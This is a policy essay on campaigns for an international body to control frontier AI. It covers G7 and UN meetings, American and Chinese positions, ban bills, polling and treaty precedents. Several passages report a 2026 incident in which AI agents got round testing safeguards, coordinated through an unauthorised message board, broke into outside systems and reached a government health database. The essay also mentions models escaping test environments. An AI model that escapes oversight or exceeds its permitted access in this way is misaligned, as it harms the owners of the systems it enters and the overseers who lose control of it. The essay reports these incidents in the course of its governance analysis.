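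The break-in also contributed. The leaders' statement says that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". This clearly describes events like the one at Hugging Face, though it does not name the company. The break-in may also have made the companies' warnings more believable, so the two causes are hard to separate.

In June, a month before the break-in, AI executives had lunch with G7 leaders at Évian in France. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the country could lead one, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*.

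In September, Støre invited Carney to join the new initiative, and Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reconstructs these exchanges from interviews with leaders and their aides. Carney had already heard the companies' requests in June, so something over the summer probably made him more willing to act without Washington.

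Campaigners may still have supplied some of the ideas. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026), and researchers and campaigners had made that comparison for years. But AI executives had made it too, and the leaders left out the campaigners' main demands, which were prohibitions and a pause.

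### The Security Council meeting

France did not sign the Call, but as president of the UN Security Council in September, it arranged a meeting on frontier AI on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke at the meeting. Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

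Recent incidents probably shaped the discussion. Two days before the meeting, the UN's scientific panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the break-in through an unauthorised message board, and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also gained access to a government database of health statistics.

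Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate that month, up from five speeches four years earlier. The break-in cannot explain the whole increase, because AI also became far more capable and more widely used over those years. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the attention to incidents in which people lost control of AI and to warnings from company insiders.

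### The American refusal

In his General Assembly speech on 22 September, President Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the refusal in the Security Council the next day. Kratsios said talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. He said each country should regulate for its own people, and that the speed of AI progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" (News' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026)).

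The United States held this position before the break-in and has kept it since. Kratsios said in February that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In June, at a summit of the Pax Silica countries, an American official presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restrictions (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

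Trump's main stated reason is the race with China. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that week, he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." This reason would apply to almost any body that gave China a say over American companies, even one with modest powers.

The administration does accept some safety work within the United States. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios told the Security Council the government had worked with AI companies on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. In September, after the break-in, six companies also made voluntary safety promises at the White House. These promises fit a policy of dealing directly with companies and did not commit the government to seek an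 international agreement.

### China and the incident hotline

China did not sign the Call for Control either, but it supports international oversight through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised Pax Silica for forcing countries to pick sides. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) both contrast China's position with the American refusal.

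China supports a framework but might not accept a slowdown. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace development as fearmongering. Amodei had paired it with tighter chip export controls meant to keep democracies ahead, which gave China reason to see a slowdown as a way to hold it back. The Brussels Times concludes that neither government intends to slow down. A consensus-based framework would also let China, like any other member, block rules it disliked.

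At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a hotline for each country to warn the other about high-risk AI incidents. It is the only AI safety arrangement known to have come out of the summit. The hotline can help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not create an inspectorate or limit what either country builds.

The hotline's subject suggests that the summer's incidents had some influence. However, rival powers have long used hotlines for military emergencies, and the two governments could have wanted one for AI even without the break-in. The evidence that campaigners had any influence is weaker still, since none of the main campaigns had made a hotline its central demand.

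### The Paris call in November

The sponsors next issued a joint statement with companies rather than making a proposal in the General Assembly. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. The meeting produced the statement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

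The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when something goes wrong. Evaluators' non-sensitive findings would go into a public directory. The French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

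Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, joined the meeting, so Washington was willing to listen. Britain and Japan also took part without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could choose different ways of overseeing AI models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), four civil society organisations signed the Paris call: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent supporter of the campaigns, founded LawZero. But signing a declaration does not show that an organisation influenced it, and the governments and companies mostly promised things they had already said they favoured.

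The Paris call overlaps with the first two requests of the Call for Control, on testing and on reporting incidents, but it did not create the institution requested in the third. Leaders of 20 countries had endorsed the September statement, but only five of those countries signed the Paris call in November, perhaps because Macron had invited only a few governments.

### Bills for an international ban

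Some legislators want their governments to go further and seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 with support from several parties. It would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it the first such bill in the world.

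ControlAI offers the clearest case since the Hugging Face break-in of a campaign influencing a government proposal or bill. It had been briefing legislators since late 2024, and more than 70 parliamentarians called on Burnham to adopt what Miotti describes as its bill. They made the appeal three days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and said colleagues believed superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti also cites the break-in. The campaign had a text ready when these events made legislators more willing to support it.

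The bill is still unlikely to become law in its present form. Bills from individual British legislators seldom pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time, and Burnham's government has preferred cooperation on testing. It did not even sign the milder Paris call. The 70 supporters are also a small share of a Parliament with 650 elected members and hundreds of peers.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. ControlAI has given its own draft bill to congressional offices in both parties, but it is not clear whether Sanders and Casar drew on it. The Sanders and Casar proposal would need a majority in both chambers and then Trump's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override his veto. Any bill they introduce in 2026 will lapse if it has not passed when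 the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Some Republicans have shown signs of sympathy. Vice President J.D. Vance warned AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but the administration's policy on international control did not change.

Each bill would oblige a government to seek an agreement that other states would have to negotiate, so neither would found an institution by itself. ControlAI does not insist on a new regulator. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use Western control over advanced chips to stop others from building it. A government could therefore accept the campaign's main demand and still decide that it did not need an international AI body.

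## Do the conditions of past successes hold for AI?

The conditions that favoured past campaigns hold fairly well for a modest AI body but poorly for a powerful one. Campaigners have a triggering event, a worried public and two governments willing to lead. But an inspectorate or a ban would require large sacrifices from the United States and China, and neither measure would achieve much without their participation.

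### The triggering event

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a shock like those that preceded many earlier institutions. It affected political leaders, who alluded to it when they called for control of frontier AI in September, but it seems to have changed public opinion much less. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 per cent in September.

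Most of the public's concern arose before the break-in. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026.

Unlike the battle of Solferino or the bombing of Hiroshima, the break-in killed nobody. Landmine campaigners could introduce ministers to people who had lost their legs, while AI campaigners are mostly warning of harm that has not happened yet. This makes it easier for governments to treat the incidents as engineering failures. A worse event would not guarantee an institution, since Hiroshima did not lead to one.

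### What the polls show

In late September the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent thought it too slow. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

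Other polls show the same general mood. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys, leaving out any that let people volunteer to take part. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it and 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned.

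Question wording affects poll results more when the risk is extreme. When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, the widely quoted total of 73 per cent. A month later, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post asked people to rate several risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Both results can be true, because people can worry about something they think fairly unlikely. A campaign that quotes only the 73 per cent makes the public sound more convinced of the danger than it is.

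Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives that pollsters offer:

- Quinnipiac University Poll gave four choices. Only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down.
- The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey in which 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue.
- Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven.
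- Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of voters agreed with the Sanders and Casar proposal to ban superintelligence, in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm.

Campaigners can therefore claim majority support for slowing AI down more safely than for stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached the same conclusion from its own poll. Support is broadest for rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

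These questions mostly concern American companies and rules, so they are weak evidence that voters want an international body. A more relevant survey is the Future of Life Institute's, in which respondents were asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, and international scientific organisations were among the top three choices. But the institute campaigns for a prohibition, and a scientific organisation would be much less intrusive than foreign inspectors in American data centres.

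### Does concern change votes?

Evidence from the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 is mixed. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. AI came last in post-election polling described at a Newsweek webinar by Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican research firm. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes him as saying that only 1 per cent named AI as what drove their vote.

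Data centres mattered more to voters. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. The gap between Buchanan's 1 per cent and the exit poll's combined 56 per cent comes largely from the questions, since Buchanan's figure counts people who put AI first, while the exit poll asked how much data centres mattered.

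Opposition to data centres is only loosely connected to the risks that the campaigns for an AI body stress. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 13 per cent a general distrust of AI and its makers. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This does not prove that the issue changed anyone's vote, but candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned as if it could.

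So far, politicians have an electoral reason to restrict data centres, but much less reason to negotiate with China about superintelligence. A campaign can succeed without threatening many politicians' seats, as Jubilee 2000 did, but the debt relief it won was cheap.

### A precise proposal and a sponsor

The AI campaigns with the most signatures do not endorse any of the precise proposals for an AI body. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court also united its members on loose terms, but governments already had a draft statute from the International Law Commission to argue over. AI campaigns have no equivalent text. The October scientists' letter comes closest, because it proposes a register of AI systems that escape their test environments, which is a defined job that a small office could do.

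The prospects for a state sponsor are better. Norway and Finland have endorsed the idea, and Norway has experience from convening the cluster munitions talks in 2007. But the sponsors of successful treaties also set a place and a date. In October 1996 Canada gave governments a year to conclude a landmine treaty. In their September statement, the leaders asked states to "explore" an institution but gave no deadline.

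### Cost and gatekeepers

Controls on frontier AI would mainly restrict the few countries that develop it, so support from other governments is easy to get and not very informative. Kenya or Finland would give up little by letting inspectors into the largest data centres, just as the members of the nuclear ban treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up when they joined.

President Trump is the main gatekeeper, and he has rejected international control of AI. The AP-NORC poll found that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but he does not need their approval to refuse talks. Campaigners can try to persuade him, wait for his successor in January 2029, or design a body that works without his consent.

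Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, so some of the other gatekeepers will change in January 2027. Representative Casar has said that the new House majority must make AI a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Congress can hold hearings, write domestic rules and pay for research on verification. It cannot make a president negotiate, and a treaty would still need 67 votes in the Senate. Voters have not given either party a clear mandate on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well.

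China has fewer gatekeepers, but campaigners can hardly reach them. Its leaders say they want a global framework through the UN, but it is unclear what limits on Chinese companies they would accept.

### The hold-out problem in numbers

The Rome Statute could take effect once any sixty states, less than a third of the world's countries, had ratified it. The court could therefore start work without the United States, China, Russia or India. Each new member extended the court's authority to its own territory and citizens, so even a partial membership was useful.

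The number of members is a much poorer measure of an AI inspectorate's coverage. The United States and China have more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power. Without them, an inspectorate that all of the roughly 190 other countries joined would cover less than one fifth. Sixty average members from these countries would cover far less.

Negotiators could set a threshold in computing power, as the tropical timber agreement did with votes and imports. If a treaty took effect once its members held 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, it would need at least one of the United States and China to start. It could start with only one of them if the other held no more than 40 per cent, and would then restrain that member but not its rival. A threshold high enough to require both would prevent this, but would also let either country keep the treaty out of force.

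The loss from a hold-out depends on the design, as these rough judgements suggest:

| Design | If the United States stays out | If China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Can still report, but with less company data | Can still report, with less Chinese data |
| Register of security failures | Misses many of the leading developers, unless they report voluntarily | Misses Chinese incidents but remains useful |
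| Standards board | Can reach American companies only through their sales and suppliers abroad | Covers the American companies, which would complain of unfair competition |
| Body to coordinate a slowdown | Fails | Probably fails, because the American companies will slow only if rivals do |
| Inspectorate | Cannot enter the American data centres | Could inspect American sites, but Washington would be unlikely to accept inspection alone |
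| Treaty ban | Fails | Fails, unless export controls on chips stop Chinese developers |

American absence would weaken the first three designs more than Chinese absence would, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. The last three designs need both countries.

A standards board could partly get around the problem in a similar way to the criminal court. The court can try Americans for crimes committed in a member state, and the board's members could apply its rules to American AI products sold in their markets. The rules would not cover a model that a company trained and used only in the United States, even though such a model could escape its test environment in California and break into computers in Norway.

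### How AI compares with nuclear technology

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on arms exports to draw lessons for AI. They conclude that any agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections and failed to detect a large secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed.

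International inspectors can miss violations, and they may lack the power to punish those they find. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, rather than the International Atomic Energy Agency, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. The agency could then inspect and report, but only the UN Security Council could impose penalties. Under the same arrangement, penalties would be even harder to impose for an AI agency's findings, because the two countries it most needed to inspect can both veto the Council's decisions.

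Inspections can also stop for reasons unrelated to the weapons. Russia halted American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022, and Vladimir Putin suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran complied.

AI is easier to verify in one respect and harder in another. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count. But a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. Eoin McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that nuclear weapons are difficult to reproduce, while many AI technologies become easy to reproduce once somebody has paid for the innovation. Verification would work best before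 and during training, because afterwards inspectors would have to look for copies.

Private ownership is the other large difference. Governments develop and guard nuclear weapons, whereas companies build frontier AI and armed forces buy from them. McNamara argues that this gives governments less control and companies a much larger part in defining safety. Private ownership also makes AI experts less independent than the nuclear scientists were, because many have a financial interest in the industry.

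Private ownership does help campaigners in one way, because a government can license a company, fine it or make it admit inspectors without giving up anything of its own. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 is a closer precedent than the nuclear agreements, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, a member can also request a short-notice inspection of another member, which cannot refuse. But companies defend their secrets. The United States rejected a proposed verification system for biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information, and AI developers would have similar objections.

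This advantage shrinks as governments come to depend on the companies' models for intelligence and weapons, because an inspector in a private data centre is then also inspecting a military asset.

### Time

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, about 25 years after the first bombs. AI campaigners think they have much less time, and some AI company employees talk of catastrophe before 2030. Counted from the red lines call of September 2025, an AI body would arrive in 2029 at the pace of UN Women, in 2030 at the pace of the landmine treaty, in late 2032 at the pace of the criminal court and in 2044 at the pace of IRENA. The court took a little over seven years from the Coalition's first meeting to the day its statute took effect.

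These dates are only illustrative, since each earlier campaign built on years of others' work. The AI campaigns also have some earlier work to build on, including the 2023 proposals and the UN's scientific panel.

### A coalition of willing states

Talks among willing governments were the fastest part of the earlier campaigns. Canada's challenge led to a signed landmine treaty in 14 months, Norway's process on cluster munitions took 15 months, and Germany held a signing ceremony for IRENA nine months after the first large meeting. If Norway and Finland called a conference in early 2027, a founding text could be ready in 2028. Heads of government could act faster by issuing a declaration, as they did to create the Financial Action Task Force.

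This route could produce a standards board or a register of security failures. Members could agree on common safety tests, require companies to report incidents before selling in their markets, and share the results. The register would probably be useful first, because a hospital or power company in a member state could act on its warnings no matter where the faulty model was built.

The sponsors would have to decide whether to admit governments that oppose the project. In 1996, Canada let opponents of a mine ban attend only as observers. A similar condition would stop the United States from weakening an AI text, but many of the 20 countries behind the September statement rely on American AI and protection, and may prefer a weaker text with the United States taking part. Only five of them signed the Paris call in November, which asked for less than the statement did.

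The United States might join a standards board later, as it did with IRENA. It never joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, because joining meant giving up weapons its army wanted to keep. It would probably be more willing to join a board that mainly shared information than one that restricted what American companies could build.

### Long lobbying for a modest agency

Campaigners could instead ask for a small UN office and wait for a chance to seek more. The General Assembly decides by vote, so neither the United States nor China could block it. The office could receive incident reports, help poorer countries test AI systems and support the scientific panel. It could not enter a data centre or order a company to stop.

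Past campaigns have taken from four years, for UN Women, to three decades, for the High Commissioner for Human Rights. UN Women was quick because the UN already had four offices to merge and a Secretary-General who sponsored the plan. The AI campaigners have a panel to build on, but they will need to win over António Guterres's successor, who takes office in January 2027. Funding would also be a problem because the UN is cutting staff and the United States has been leaving international bodies. A new office might therefore depend on voluntary contributions from the governments that wanted it.

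This route suits problems that will still exist in twenty years, such as unequal access to AI, but it is poorly suited to controlling superintelligence. An agency that opened in 2044 would be too late to take part in the decisions that campaigners consider most urgent.

### Protest that pushes the great powers into talks

Only this route deals directly with the hold-outs. According to Knopf, American protest made governments start arms talks sooner or discuss a particular subject first, but had little effect on the terms. Talks on a nuclear test ban opened about four years after the fallout accident of 1954, and a partial ban followed five years later. The freeze campaign of 1980 helped bring about strategic arms talks in 1982.

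The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest parallel. Ronald Reagan, like Trump, saw little reason to negotiate early, but the campaign still led to talks sooner. Campaigners might similarly persuade an American administration to add AI testing or the pace of development to its discussions with China, which have already produced an agreement on an incident hotline.

But the freeze campaign had huge crowds and support in Congress. Protests focused on superintelligence are tiny by comparison, and the much larger movement against data centres is mainly about water, noise and electricity bills. Giugni's finding that protest works only with allies in government and favourable public opinion is somewhat encouraging. Opinion is favourable and some of the new congressional leaders are sympathetic, although the administration that would have to negotiate is not.

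Talks would not be an institution, though at best they might produce an agreement with its own arrangements for checking that it is followed, like the commission in which American and Russian officials discussed compliance with New START. That commission has not met since October 2021.

### Objections to campaigning

Some critics think that warnings about powerful AI speed up the race to build it. A government that hears that AI could decide the balance of power may conclude that it must have AI first. McNamara also thinks that talk of an AI arms race intensifies the competition, although he adds that it draws attention to the dangers. A nuclear precedent is the 1939 letter, drafted by Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, that warned Franklin Roosevelt about a possible German bomb and helped start American research on one.

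The objection is strongest against warnings that stress what the winner would gain. A warning that nobody could control the result gives a government less reason to hurry. The race between American and Chinese companies was well under way before the campaigns of 2025, and the companies have done far more than campaigners to advertise what AI can do. American voters do not seem to have concluded that speed matters most. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December that eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China.

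A second complaint, also made during the Cold War, is that campaigns put pressure only on open societies. ControlAI lobbies in Washington, London, Ottawa and Berlin, and nobody can run the same campaign in Beijing. Several leading Chinese researchers signed the red lines call, but that is not the same as lobbying their government. How much this matters depends on the demand. Anthropic's conditional pause, like the nuclear freeze, would require rivals to stop too. The objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar proposal. As Common Dreams describes it, the bill would halt advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator had set rules, whatever China did. Its supporters can reply that the United States is ahead and can wait for a while, but this reply gets weaker the longer the halt lasts.

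The companies' support for international control raises the suspicion of capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. Company leaders have funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which supports stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company called for an international organisation in the same year. At the Newsweek webinar after the election, Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, summed up the industry's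 message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

Company support does not show that a proposal is bad. Renewable energy firms stood to gain from IRENA, and the agency still did what Scheer wanted. A better test is whether the proposal contains anything the companies have refused to accept. Compulsory reporting of security failures, with penalties, passes that test better than the voluntary promises made at the White House. Campaigners can also protect themselves by declining the companies' money. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a campaign that seems to speak for them would lose support.

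Supporters of a ban fear instead that a weak body could take the place of a strong one. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is good evidence for this, because governments did not conclude a complete ban for another 33 years. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century.

Some weak bodies have grown, however. The International Atomic Energy Agency began with limited inspections, and after 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of checking all declared nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons. It could take on that work partly because it already had trained staff and procedures, but it also needed the treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted. A register of AI incidents might give a later inspectorate its first staff and evidence. But if the register led politicians to think they had dealt with the problem,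 campaigners for a ban would have been better off without it.
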